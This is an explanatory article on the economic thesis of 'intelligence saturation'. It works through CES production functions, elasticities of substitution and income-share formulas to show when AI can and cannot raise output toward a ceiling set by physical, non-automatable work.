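# Intelligence saturation: why ever more AI can add ever less output when other work cannot be automated

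## What intelligence saturation means

Intelligence saturation is the claim that, if what AI produces has to be combined with work that AI cannot expand, adding more AI to an economy raises output by less and less, and output approaches a finite limit. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the labor economist Ioana Marinescu, both at the University of Pennsylvania, named the idea in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a working paper that the Brookings Institution published in November 2025.

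Kording illustrated the idea to Penn Today, the university's news service, with a table of books that somebody has to restack. A more intelligent person would probably finish sooner, but hands need a certain minimum time to move that many books, however intelligent the person is. In an op-ed, *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, he and Marinescu use the example of a baseball batter. The batter's brain predicts the path of the ball and coordinates dozens of muscles, but a batter with an infinitely smarter brain would still miss some pitches, because they are out of reach or too fast for the body to meet.

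### The dispute behind the term

Kording and Marinescu were answering two groups of people who look at the same technology and expect very different economies.

AI researchers regularly deal with exponential trends. Kording and Marinescu collect figures showing that the price of having AI do a given task, such as generating text, halves about every six months, while the price of computation in general halves about every two years. If the whole economy followed a trend like that, growth would explode. Some technologists expect this to happen and call it the singularity.

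US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, according to an article by the economist Charles Jones summarized on the blog Conversable Economist (2026). It kept to that pace through electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. On that record, AI looks like one more general-purpose technology, useful nearly everywhere but unable to change the growth rate. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people today have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than people had in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

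The camps are not sharply divided. Jones also thinks that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, and that growth may well speed up. Economists' estimates of how much AI will add to productivity growth over the coming decade also differ widely. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate of less than 0.1 percentage points a year, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that puts it at 0.7 points.

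Kording and Marinescu want AI researchers and economists to argue about measurable parameters instead of outcomes. The parameter that matters most for output is how easily the products of virtual work can replace the products of physical work. Something like the boom AI researchers expect becomes possible if the replacement is easy, while the economists' caution makes sense if it is hard. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, similarly traces the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks in production.

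### The basic terms, with small numbers

A production function is a formula that gives the output for any amounts of inputs. The table of books can serve as an example, with invented numbers. The physical handling takes ten minutes per table, however intelligent the stacker is. A stacker with one unit of intelligence loses another ten minutes to hesitation and mistakes. Two units reduce that loss to five minutes, and five units reduce it to two.

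| Units of intelligence | Minutes per table | Tables per hour | Tables per hour added by the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 12 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 10.1 | 5.94 | 0.0006 |

The last column shows the marginal product of intelligence, which is the extra output from one more unit of intelligence while the other inputs stay fixed. It falls with each row, which economists call diminishing returns. Saturation is a stronger condition because it also requires a limit on output, however much intelligence is added. Here output always stays below six tables an hour, which is what this pair of hands can do with no time wasted.

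Diminishing returns do not imply a ceiling on output, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose tables per hour rose with the square root of intelligence, so that one unit gave 3 tables, four units gave 6, and a hundred gave 30. Each unit would add less than the one before it, but output would still grow without limit. In his blog post *Intelligence saturation*, Kording first describes diminishing returns, saying that intelligence helps less and less as more of it arrives. He introduces the ceiling later, when he adds that physical capacity is fixed.

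Which of these patterns holds depends on how well one input can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ: the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Butter and margarine have a high σ in many kitchens, since a small price difference sends cooks from one to the other. Planes and pilots have a low one. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that the head of the AI company Anthropic published in October 2024, points out that an air force with no planes to spare gains little by hiring more pilots. If σ were 0.5 in that case, a 1 percent fall in the cost of pilots relative to planes would raise the number of pilots per plane by only half a percent. Inputs with σ below 1 are complements in the sense that matters here, and inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes. (The invented numbers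 for the books correspond to a σ of one half.)

Kording and Marinescu apply this to an economy with two sectors. The intelligence sector is work that people can do purely by processing information, and so remotely, like writing a lesson plan. The physical sector is work that needs bodies, machines or presence, like running a classroom. Surgery and live courtroom advocacy count as physical because somebody has to be in the room, even though they are as mentally demanding as anything in the intelligence sector.

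### Automation and more AI are different things

Automation means that AI takes over a task from people. When a firm uses software to answer customer emails instead of its staff, the automated share of intelligence tasks rises. Adding AI capital means using more computing power for tasks that AI already does, so that the firm answers more emails or answers them better. Kording and Marinescu define AI capital as effective computing power, which is hardware multiplied by its rate of use and by the efficiency of the algorithms. A better algorithm therefore counts as more AI capital even without new hardware.

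The distinction matters because saturation is about AI capital. More computing power on a fixed list of tasks pushes output toward the ceiling and, once AI does all the intelligence work, leaves the ceiling where it was. Automation can raise the ceiling, because people who leave virtual work for physical work add to physical output. (What this does to their wages is a separate and less cheerful question.)

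Some historical evidence suggests that automating new tasks has mattered far more than improving the machines that do already automated ones. Jones and Tonetti asked what would have happened in the US private business sector if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while machines and workers improved at their actual rates. They calculate that 87 percent of the growth up to 2023 in total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labor do not account for, would have disappeared. The figure should be treated with some caution because the paper is preliminary and they dated the automation of tasks by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research, a step they call heroic. If it is even roughly right, the saturation thesis depends heavily on there being a limit to which tasks can be automated.

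### The argument in four steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the thesis is short.

1. Output needs both intelligence and physical work.
2. Neither can fully stand in for the other.
3. AI expands only intelligence, or expands it far faster than physical work.
4. Therefore extra intelligence adds less and less, and the physical sector limits output.

Kording and Marinescu use the term "effector", from robotics and neuroscience, to explain why intelligence and physical action are both needed. An effector is a physical thing that changes the world, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. Intelligence makes the effector less wasteful. Once the waste is gone, the effector is working at its physical and institutional limits, and more intelligence cannot improve it further.

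This is persuasive for a shovel, but less so for a whole economy, because output can require both inputs and still have no ceiling. In the square-root example, suppose output is proportional to the square root of the product of intelligence and handling capacity. If either is missing, no tables get restacked, but with some of both, output grows without limit as intelligence grows. Kording and Marinescu are right that nobody can build a car with pure intelligence, but this shows only that both inputs are necessary. To produce a ceiling, the second premise has to mean that σ is below 1. Kording and Marinescu assume this in their baseline model, and the formula for the limit follows from it. They also say that nobody has measured σ between these two sectors directly.

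The difference in speed is easier to document. A price that halves every six months falls to about a millionth of its starting level in ten years. Capital input in the United States grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024, according to the official statistics that Kording and Marinescu use. At that rate, it grows by about 40 percent in ten years. The US population grows by less than 1 percent a year. Construction is also slow. Manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take 25.6 months on average to complete, according to Kording and Marinescu's op-ed.

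The gap in speed may not last. One reader replied under Kording's post that if robots are currently limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware, better AI should speed up robotics nearly as much as everything else. Kording and Marinescu answer that the line between the sectors can move. If robots take over much physical work, the same model applies to a "machine domain" and a "human domain", provided that some work stays on the human side. They think it will, because complex robots are expensive and regulation is likely.

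What "limits" means in the conclusion also depends on whether physical input grows. Output has a fixed ceiling if physical input is fixed, but the ceiling rises slowly if physical input grows slowly, and the question is then how fast the economy can grow beneath it.

This machinery predates 2025. Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of 1993, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, described production as a chain of essential tasks in which the weak links, those that lag behind the others, hold back output. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applied that idea to AI and combined it with William Baumol's older observation about sectors whose productivity grows slowly. Amodei's essay then urged people to think about the "marginal returns to intelligence", and the economist Benjamin Jones used that passage as the epigraph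 of a paper. Kording and Marinescu mainly add the split into two sectors. Earlier models of automation used a single elasticity between all tasks, whereas theirs has separate elasticities within each sector and between the two. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses a similar division, treating physical capital as a complement to cognitive work, whether people or AI supply that work.

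### What does not follow

Intelligence saturation can occur even if AI keeps getting better at everything virtual. People often confuse this argument with the separate hypothesis that intelligence itself tops out. The newsletter Noahpinion distinguishes bottlenecks around AI from ideas like that of the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder", since a ball can only get so round. Kording and Marinescu allow for each increase in computing power adding less intelligence, but their ceiling on output does not depend on this. Noahpinion also notes that an AI model has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that had stood for 87 years, while employment in long-distance trucking is slightly higher than it was a decade ago. That is roughly what one would expect if the intelligence sector were advancing much faster than the physical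 one, though other explanations also fit.

AI can still have a large effect when there is a ceiling on what it adds to output. Kording and Marinescu let AI take over every task in the intelligence sector, and they suggest that the sector is large, since 60 percent of workers could telework at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. Kording calls the result "significant yet bounded". Conversable Economist reports one of Charles Jones's illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. That gain is far from a singularity, but it equals about nine years of growth at the usual 2 percent.

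The limit may be far off. In the book example, a stacker with one unit of intelligence is halfway to the ceiling. By the same formula, a stacker with a tenth of a unit would manage about half a table an hour and could improve elevenfold before reaching the limit set by the hands. We can't tell from the four steps which of these stackers today's economy resembles.

AI may also raise the ceiling. Amodei accepts that the speed of the physical world, missing data and human institutions will limit what intelligence can do at first. But he expects AI to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. He treats only limits like the laws of physics as absolute. Kording and Marinescu's ceiling holds for a given amount of physical input, and Amodei is in effect predicting that AI will reduce the physical input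 needed for a given result.

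## Why output has an upper limit when the two sectors are complements

The ceiling on output follows from a formula that economists have used since the 1960s to describe everything from single industries to whole countries. Kording and Marinescu write total output as

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This is a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) function. Y is the economy's output, P is what the physical sector produces, and I is what the intelligence sector produces. A surgeon's hours and the operating room both go into producing P, while office workers and AI both go into producing I. The weight τ (tau), between 0 and 1, measures how important the physical sector is, and the intelligence sector's weight is 1 − τ.

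The exponent ρ (rho) is calculated from the elasticity of substitution, σ, as ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. An elasticity of 0.5 gives ρ = −1, 0.6 gives −2/3, and 2 gives 1/2. At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula is undefined because it contains 1/ρ. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches Y = P^τ × I^(1 − τ), which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function. With equal weights, this is the square root of the product of P and I.

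The whole expression is a kind of average of P and I. With ρ = 1 it is an ordinary weighted average, in which plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. Lower values of ρ pull the average toward whichever is scarcer. If P and I both double, Y doubles whatever the value of σ, so output has an upper limit only when one of them grows and the other stays fixed.

### Why the intelligence term vanishes

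Hold P fixed, let σ be below 1, and let I grow.

1. Since σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and a negative power is one divided by a positive power. At σ = 0.6, for example, I^ρ is 1/I^(2/3).
2. As I grows, I^ρ therefore shrinks toward zero, and the whole intelligence term (1 − τ)I^ρ shrinks with it.
3. The sum in the brackets falls toward τP^ρ, which is the physical term alone.
4. The outer exponent 1/ρ is negative too, so a smaller sum in the brackets means a larger output. But the sum never falls below τP^ρ, so output never rises above (τP^ρ)^(1/ρ), which simplifies to τ^(1/ρ)P.

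The upper limit on output, τ^(1/ρ)P, does not depend on I, so adding AI does not change it. The limit is proportional to P, so 10 percent more physical production raises it by 10 percent.

The negative powers are easiest to interpret at σ = 0.5, where the formula becomes Y = 1/(τ/P + (1 − τ)/I). We can then read the two terms in the denominator as the time a unit of output takes in each sector. In the example of the restacked books, more intelligence cut the time lost to hesitation and mistakes but didn't change the handling time. At other values of σ below 1, the terms are no longer times, but each still limits output, and increasing I can remove only the intelligence sector's term.

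If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so I^ρ and output both grow without limit as I grows. The formula then also gives some output when P is zero, meaning no physical work is done at all. That is hard to believe of an economy that makes cars and meals. If production needs both sectors and σ is constant, σ cannot be above 1. It could still be exactly 1, which is the square-root case, where output has no ceiling.

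The same limit can apply to capital other than AI. As Kording and Marinescu point out, economists commonly treat ordinary capital and labor as complements, and the same algebra then limits how much output more trucks can add when the number of drivers is fixed.

### The same inputs at three elasticities

Suppose the two sectors have equal weights (τ = 0.5) and P stays at 1. At σ = 0.6 and I = 10, the intelligence term is 10^(−2/3), or about 0.215. The average of 1 and 0.215 is about 0.608, and raising that to the power of −1.5 gives an output of 2.11. The same steps give the other entries in the table, except at σ = 1, which uses the Cobb–Douglas form.

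| Intelligence output (I) | Y at σ = 0.6 | Y at σ = 1 | Y at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.11 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.64 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.79 | 32 | 266 |
| Limit as I grows | 2.83 | none | none |

Returns diminish at σ = 0.6 and also at σ = 1. When I is 1, one more small unit of it adds output at a rate of 0.5 in both cases. By the time I reaches 1,000, that marginal product has fallen to about 0.016 at σ = 1 and to about 0.00003 at σ = 0.6. Yet output saturates only at σ = 0.6. At σ = 1 every tenfold increase in I multiplies output by 3.2, and it goes on doing so forever. At σ = 0.6 the first tenfold increase multiplies output by 2.11, the next by 1.25 and the one after that by 1.05. (At σ = 2 the marginal product falls as well, but it levels off at a quarter and never gets near zero.)

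Evidence that each extra unit of intelligence adds less output than the last is therefore consistent with every column in the table. Output has an upper limit only if the marginal product falls fast enough that the sum of all future additions is finite.

Two complementary economies can also differ more than the table suggests. At σ = 0.6, output reaches 90 percent of its ceiling once I has grown about 51-fold, which would take less than three years if I doubled every six months. At σ = 0.9, the ceiling is 512, and a thousandfold increase in I raises output only to about 17. Reaching 90 percent of that ceiling would require I to grow by a factor of roughly 200 million billion, which would take 29 years at the same doubling rate. Output in this economy has an upper limit, but people living in it would have little reason to notice for decades.

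### From weights to income shares

The weight τ is awkward to work with because its value depends on the units in which we measure P and I, and no statistical office publishes it. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that such weights are hard to determine and choose an illustrative value. Jones and Tonetti instead use the share of income that a sector earns, which national accounts record. They divide the economy's tasks into those that machines come to perform with infinite productivity and those that stay as they were. Their derivation, translated into the two sectors, goes as follows.

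1. In competitive markets, firms pay each input its marginal product. Differentiating the CES function gives a marginal product of physical output equal to τ(P/Y)^(ρ − 1).
2. Multiplying this by P and dividing by Y gives the physical sector's share of income, τ(P/Y)^ρ. If the intelligence sector earns a share s, the physical sector earns 1 − s, so 1 − s = τ(P/Y)^ρ.
3. When intelligence becomes infinitely productive, output rises from Y to the ceiling τ^(1/ρ)P. The ratio of new output to old is τ^(1/ρ)P/Y.
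4. That ratio is the expression for 1 − s raised to the power 1/ρ. Since 1/ρ equals −σ/(1 − σ), output gets multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The weight and the units no longer appear in the formula, so the limit depends only on the income share, which we can look up, and σ, which still has to be estimated. In the example with equal weights, intelligence earns half of all income when I = P = 1, so the limit is again 2 to the power of 1.5, or 2.83.

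The income share also helps show how far today's economy is from its ceiling, which the basic argument leaves open. In the example at σ = 0.6, the intelligence sector's share falls from 50 percent at I = 1 to 18 percent at I = 10 and 1 percent at I = 1,000. At I = 10, the formula gives a remaining gain of 34 percent, which matches the rise in output from 2.11 to its ceiling of 2.83. For a given σ, the larger the sector's share of income, the more it can still add to output.

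At σ = 1 the shares would stay at 50 percent throughout, and at σ = 2 the intelligence sector's share would climb toward 100 percent. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, gives historical examples of a sector's share falling and rising. Farming became vastly more productive and shrank to 1 or 2 percent of US output, whereas textiles became more productive during Britain's Industrial Revolution and grew as a share of the British economy. The comparison is loose, since Britain sold much of its cloth abroad, but it shows that rapid automation can either raise or lower a sector's share.

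### Software and cognitive work

Jones and Tonetti apply their formula to software and to cognitive work. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. For cognitive work, they start with labor's share of GDP, roughly two thirds, and assume that half of it pays for tasks a remote worker with a computer could do, which makes s one third. The table extends their calculation to four elasticities. Its last column replaces infinite productivity with a thousandfold increase.

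| σ | Exponent σ/(1 − σ) | Infinite software (s = 2%) | Infinite cognitive work (s = 1/3) | Cognitive work × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.20 | 38 | 5.9 |

At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, infinite software would make the country less than 1 percent richer. In a May 2026 talk, Jones uses the simpler rule of thumb that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by that task's share of GDP. Infinite software would add 2 percent by that rule. The rule holds only when σ = 0.5 and the sector is small. For cognitive work at the same σ, it gives a gain of 33 percent, while the full formula gives 50 percent.

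Jones has used the 19 percent gain from replacing all cognitive labor as an illustration. This figure assumes σ = 0.3, and it is strikingly small given that productivity becomes infinite in a third of the economy. It should be treated with caution, because the result is very sensitive to σ. With the same income share, the formula multiplies output by about 38 at σ = 0.9 and by about 2,200 at σ = 0.95. This is because the exponent has 1 − σ in its denominator, so it grows without limit as σ approaches 1.

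Even the elasticities in economists' current models of AI differ enough to change the result substantially. Jones and Tonetti assume 0.3 between tasks, Kording and Marinescu assume 0.6 between their two sectors, and Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, assume 0.5 between tasks. With s at one third, the gains are 19, 84 and 50 percent respectively. These figures are not rival forecasts, because the elasticities describe slightly different things, but they show how much the result depends on a parameter that the modeller chooses.

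The last column softens the contrast somewhat. At low elasticities, assuming infinite improvement makes little difference, because a thousandfold improvement already brings nearly the whole gain. At σ = 0.9, a thousandfold improvement multiplies output by 5.9, far below the ceiling of 38. Someone who believes that σ is 0.9 should therefore expect very large gains from AI but should not expect the ceiling to limit them.

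Jones and Tonetti also use the formula to argue that σ must be below 1. If σ were 1 or more, making any single task infinitely productive would send output to infinity, even a task as minor as software, which is 2 percent of the economy. This is a good argument against σ = 1 for narrow tasks, but we can't observe infinite productivity, and very large finite improvements are weaker evidence. Jones cites the 100-million-fold increase in transistors since the early 1970s as support for weak links. But if σ were exactly 1 and computers earned a steady 3 percent of income, roughly their current share in US private business, a 100-million-fold increase in computing would multiply output by only 100 million to the power of 0.03, or about 1.7. We would therefore see modest gains from enormous amounts of computing whether σ was 1 or below 1. Changes in the income share are better evidence, because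 the share would stay constant if σ were 1.

All of these calculations also assume that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is constant. The ceiling depends on σ when I is already enormous, which could differ from σ today. For example, a hospital can easily move its routine consultations online, so remote and in-person care look like good substitutes at first. But the remaining work is surgery and nursing, where substitution is much harder. The assumption can also make substitution look harder than it is. In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital and labor as a whole are easier to substitute than the tasks themselves, because firms can change which tasks they give to machines.

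### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists know a version of this argument as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a program spends a fraction f of its running time on work that can run n times faster, the whole program runs faster by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/n)

The speedup stays below 1/(1 − f) however large n gets. If a third of a program's time goes to work that can be sped up, the program can never run more than 1.5 times as fast. The speedup exactly matches the CES result at σ = 0.5 for every value of n, with the fraction of time f in place of the income share.

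Jones gives an example that fits the law. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If an analyst used to spend a third of the day inverting matrices, automating that task lets them do at most 1.5 times as much work in a day.

Amdahl's law is a helpful introduction to the subject, but it can mislead when applied to an economy. In a computer, σ is 0.5 because the durations of the two kinds of work add up. Nothing comparable fixes σ for an economy. If σ is 0.3, the gains are smaller than Amdahl's law would give, and if it is 0.75, they are considerably larger.

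### Perfect complements

Output can have an upper limit even if the economy doesn't combine P and I in rigid proportions. Rigid proportions are the extreme case of σ = 0, which economists call perfect complements, such as left and right shoes. Output is then the smaller of P and I, in suitable units, so if the two start in balance, extra intelligence adds nothing, even at first.

Saturation does not require anything this strict, only that σ be below 1. In the example with equal weights, output can nearly triple before it levels off at σ = 0.6, and it can rise 512-fold at σ = 0.9. Showing that firms have some room to substitute therefore does not refute the thesis, but more room to substitute means a higher ceiling, perhaps one too high to be interesting.

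The image of a chain and its weakest link describes perfect complements. Jones remarks that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. In a real chain, it would have no effect if all 20 links were equally strong to begin with. In an economy where each of the 20 links earned an equal share of income, the formula implies that output would more than double at σ = 0.3 and rise almost sevenfold at σ = 0.5. Those are large effects by most standards, although they are small compared with an infinite increase in the strength of 17 links.

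### Decreasing returns inside AI

Everything so far has been about how much I adds to output. There is a separate question about how much AI capital it takes to produce I. Machine-learning researchers find that a model's performance improves as a power of the computing power behind it, so that doubling the computing power brings less than a doubling in performance. Kording and Marinescu build this in with an exponent, θ (theta), which can be at most 1. Once AI does all the intelligence work, their intelligence output is the stock of AI capital raised to the power θ. (How well intelligence tasks can replace one another then no longer matters.)

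They set θ at 0.94 in their baseline. Raising I a thousandfold would then take about 1,550 times as much AI capital, or a million times as much if θ were 0.5. With AI capital doubling every six months, that would take a little over five years in the baseline and about ten years with θ at 0.5. A lower θ slows the growth of I, but I still grows without limit, because any positive power of a quantity that grows without limit does too.

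A θ below 1 does not by itself put an upper limit on output. Kording and Marinescu describe it as an additional channel for intelligence saturation, which overstates its effect if saturation means that output has a finite limit. When σ is 1 or above, a low θ makes output grow more slowly, but still without limit. When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling of τ^(1/ρ)P regardless of θ, and a low θ only delays the approach to it. AI's own returns could set a limit only if I had a maximum, and under a power law it has none.

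### What happens when workers change sectors

The derivation holds P fixed, and Jones and Tonetti likewise state that their formula assumes no other changes. But automating cognitive work frees people, some of whom would move into physical work.

Perfect complements show most clearly how much moving workers between sectors can raise output. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, half in the intelligence sector and half in the physical sector, and each unit of output needs one worker's product from both, so the economy produces 50 units. AI then takes over the intelligence sector and produces an unlimited amount of I. If the 50 displaced workers stay at home, output remains at 50, because more I adds nothing unless the physical sector also grows. If they all move to the physical sector and are as productive as the workers already there, output doubles to 100.

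The same reasoning works at any elasticity below 1. If production uses only labor and a fraction s of the workforce moves across, P rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). The ceiling is proportional to P, so it rises by the same factor. The total gain then becomes

(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

where the exponent has grown by exactly 1. Jones and Tonetti arrive at this exponent when they work out why automation makes the remaining labor more productive: the same number of people concentrate on fewer tasks. At σ = 0 the expression reduces to 1/(1 − s), which is also the limit in Amdahl's law. This is no coincidence. The analyst with the matrices needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions and moves freely between them, so we can describe the analyst's day either as perfect complements with mobile labor or as σ = 0.5 with everything else fixed.

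Workers who move to other jobs still need tools and premises. Suppose that, in Jones and Tonetti's cognitive case, all cognitive workers move into other jobs at the same pay, which doubles the labor available there, while the stock of machines and buildings, which earns a third of GDP, stays fixed. The upper limit on the output gain then rises from 19 percent to about 48 percent at σ = 0.3 and from 50 percent to 100 percent at σ = 0.5, so moving workers raises the limit substantially but doesn't remove it.

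Epoch AI includes this kind of movement in its estimate. It used GPT-4o to classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations and found that 34 percent of the tasks can be done remotely. It then combined remote and non-remote work in a CES function, assuming that half of the displaced remote workers find non-remote jobs. In its pessimistic scenario, with σ = 0.5, automating remote work roughly doubles US GDP. The limit formula gives a similar figure. If nobody moved, output would rise by a factor of 1/0.66, or about 1.5. When half of the displaced workers move, non-remote employment rises from 66 to 83 per 100 workers, which raises the factor to about 1.9.

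A good part of Epoch AI's doubling thus comes from people changing jobs. The model's production function contains no physical capital, so 26 percent more people in non-remote work produce 26 percent more, even without additional kitchens or cranes. In the optimistic scenario, with σ = 10, output grows more than tenfold, and job changes hardly matter because remote work can replace nearly everything else.

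Displaced cognitive workers also need time to move. Korinek and colleagues model this as a search for jobs in other occupations, with switching being difficult. The elasticity affects how many workers have to search. When AI helps people do a task with 10 percent less labor, the task gets cheaper and customers want more of it. At σ = 0.5, the extra demand absorbs about half of the labor saved, and the workers who supplied the other half have to find other work. In the most extreme of their scenarios, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Those people add to neither P nor I, so for some years output can stay well below the level that full mobility would allow.

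An economy can also reallocate its workers only once. In the example with equal weights and σ = 0.6, moving half of the workforce into the physical sector raises the ceiling from 2.83 to 5.66. After that, there is nobody left to move, and the ceiling rises further only if the physical sector gets more workers or equipment from elsewhere, or becomes more productive with those it has.

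## Which work counts as non-automatable

The ceiling on output is proportional to what the physical sector produces, so it depends on which work belongs to that sector. Economists define the sector in several ways, and the choice of definition can put teachers, judges or hotel staff inside or outside it.

### Presence instead of rules

Older studies of automation classified tasks as cognitive or manual, and as routine or non-routine, where a routine task is one for which a programmer can write down the rules. This classification suited ordinary software, which can do a bookkeeper's sums but can't manage a company. According to figures that Kording and Marinescu use, routine jobs fell from 49 percent of cognitive jobs in 1976–1989 to about 35 percent in 2018. The classification suits current AI less well, because language models draft essays and legal arguments for which nobody wrote down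 any rules.

Kording and Marinescu classify work by whether somebody has to be present. They count as physical every job that the older scheme calls manual, along with cognitive jobs that people must do in person or whose in-person version customers regard as a different product. Surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching therefore move from the cognitive side to the physical side.

Some evidence supports counting teaching as non-automatable. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, US school districts that taught remotely had significantly worse results than those that kept classrooms open. This suggests that a teacher's presence adds something that good materials alone can't provide. But schools improvised much of that remote teaching, and the gap might be smaller with a well-designed remote course.

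Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) still use the older division between cognitive and manual work. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, they assume that AI replaces cognitive workers more easily than manual ones, and conclude that governments should start taxing AI when cognitive workers begin to consider manual jobs. They would presumably class a surgeon as a cognitive worker, and so as someone AI can replace fairly easily, whereas Kording and Marinescu's scheme places surgeons in the sector that AI cannot expand.

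### Hardware and software

A third way to draw the line runs through the middle of each job. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, start from the observation that producing anything takes a physical action and a set of instructions for it. They call whatever performs the action hardware and whatever supplies the instructions software, and write

Output = F(L + K, H + Ψ)

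Here L is human physical labor, K is physical capital, H is human cognitive work and Ψ (psi) is digital software. When a surgeon operates, the hand movements belong to L and deciding where to cut belongs to H.

The plus signs mean that people and machines can replace each other within hardware and within software, but hardware and software are hard to substitute for each other. Output is zero if either is missing, and Growiec and colleagues consider an elasticity between 0 and 1 a natural choice. Like Kording and Marinescu, they derive a ceiling on output when hardware is fixed, even if software is unlimited.

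Yet they expect AI to automate all production and to speed up economic growth by an order of magnitude. Machines have been replacing muscles since about 1800, and in their model this can continue until hardware needs no human labor. Hardware then grows as fast as the economy can build machines. Physical action limits output in both papers, but the papers differ on whether people have to supply it.

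They also put computers on opposite sides. Kording and Marinescu count chips as AI capital, which belongs to the intelligence sector. Growiec and colleagues count them as hardware, because software can't run without them, and predict that computing power itself will eventually become the scarce input. This is a real advantage of their scheme, since data centers need land, power and construction crews like any other building. (They do assume that energy, raw materials and data are too cheap to hold anything up.)

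Growiec and colleagues allow that one kind of human cognitive work might never be automated. Suppose a task has two steps, and software can do the first but only a person can do the second. Software and people are then complements in the task as a whole, however well software does the first step. If an essential task has a step like this that nobody can automate or avoid, human thought remains the bottleneck permanently.

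Moravec's paradox is the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that some reasoning adults find hard is easier for machines than the movements of a small child. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds this into a model in which each task requires some amount of computing power. The amount is modest for cognitive tasks, far higher for physical tasks, and infinite for a few physical bottlenecks, for reasons such as energy needs or the speed at which a robot must react. This is close to Kording and Marinescu's view, but the model assumes the infinite requirements, and any permanent limit on automation follows from that assumption.

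### How large the physical sector is

No official statistic records whether a job needs somebody to be present. Researchers have used several substitutes for the United States.

| Measure | Share counted as physical | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who need to use their feet or legs, 2023 | 29.6% of workers | Kording and Marinescu |
| Pay in manual occupations, 2023 | 30% of earnings | Kording and Marinescu |
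| Workers who do not use a keyboard, 2023 | 34% of workers | Kording and Marinescu |
| Manual part of all jobs, 2019 | 36% of labor input | Growiec and colleagues |
| Workers who could not telework at the height of the pandemic | 40% of workers | Kording and Marinescu |
| Employment in manual occupations, 2023 | 44% of jobs | Kording and Marinescu |
| Tasks that people cannot do remotely | 66% of tasks | Epoch AI |

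Kording and Marinescu use 30 percent in their simulations. Part of the gap between this and 44 percent arises because manual jobs pay less than average, so they account for more of employment than of earnings. Growiec and colleagues divide up the content of each occupation, scoring it on things like manual dexterity, repetitive motion and time spent handling objects, and counting the rest as cognitive.

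The last figure is harder to reconcile with the others. Epoch AI's figure and the pandemic figure both concern remote work, but the first leaves 66 percent on the physical side and the second leaves 40 percent. Epoch AI's figure comes from a language model's classification of lists of tasks. The pandemic figure shows how many people could work from home in an emergency, perhaps after dropping the parts of their jobs that they couldn't do there.

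Most of these measures pick up manual effort, such as a teacher using a keyboard to type up grades, but Kording and Marinescu's definition isn't about manual effort. The 44 percent covers service, farming, construction, repair, production and transport occupations. It leaves out health practitioners (6.1 percent of jobs) and educators (5.8 percent), who are the people in Kording and Marinescu's own examples.

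Adding both groups raises the physical sector to about 56 percent of jobs and 46 percent of earnings. These figures are somewhat too high, because some people in these groups could work remotely. But they leave out sales occupations, which include cashiers and shop assistants and make up another 8.8 percent of jobs.

Counting teachers and doctors the way the definition requires nearly halves the ceiling on output. At an elasticity of 0.6, unlimited intelligence could raise output about sixfold if the physical share is 30 percent, but only about 3.2-fold if it is 46 percent. These figures assume that each sector's share of earnings is also its share of all income, which is a rough approximation because it ignores income from capital.

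### Why some work resists automation

Physical difficulty is the most familiar obstacle to automation. A hairdresser, for example, works with sharp tools a few millimeters from the ear of someone who keeps moving. Better robots might solve this engineering problem.

The line can move even before that, when robots work under a remote supervisor. Suppose a warehouse replaces ten packers with ten robots, and one person at home watches them on a screen and takes over when they get stuck. The supervisor's work is intelligence work by Kording and Marinescu's definition, because a person can do it remotely, and AI can start competing for it. The robots remain in the physical sector as capital. In the hardware–software scheme, nothing has to be reclassified, because handling the boxes was always hardware and making decisions about them was always software.

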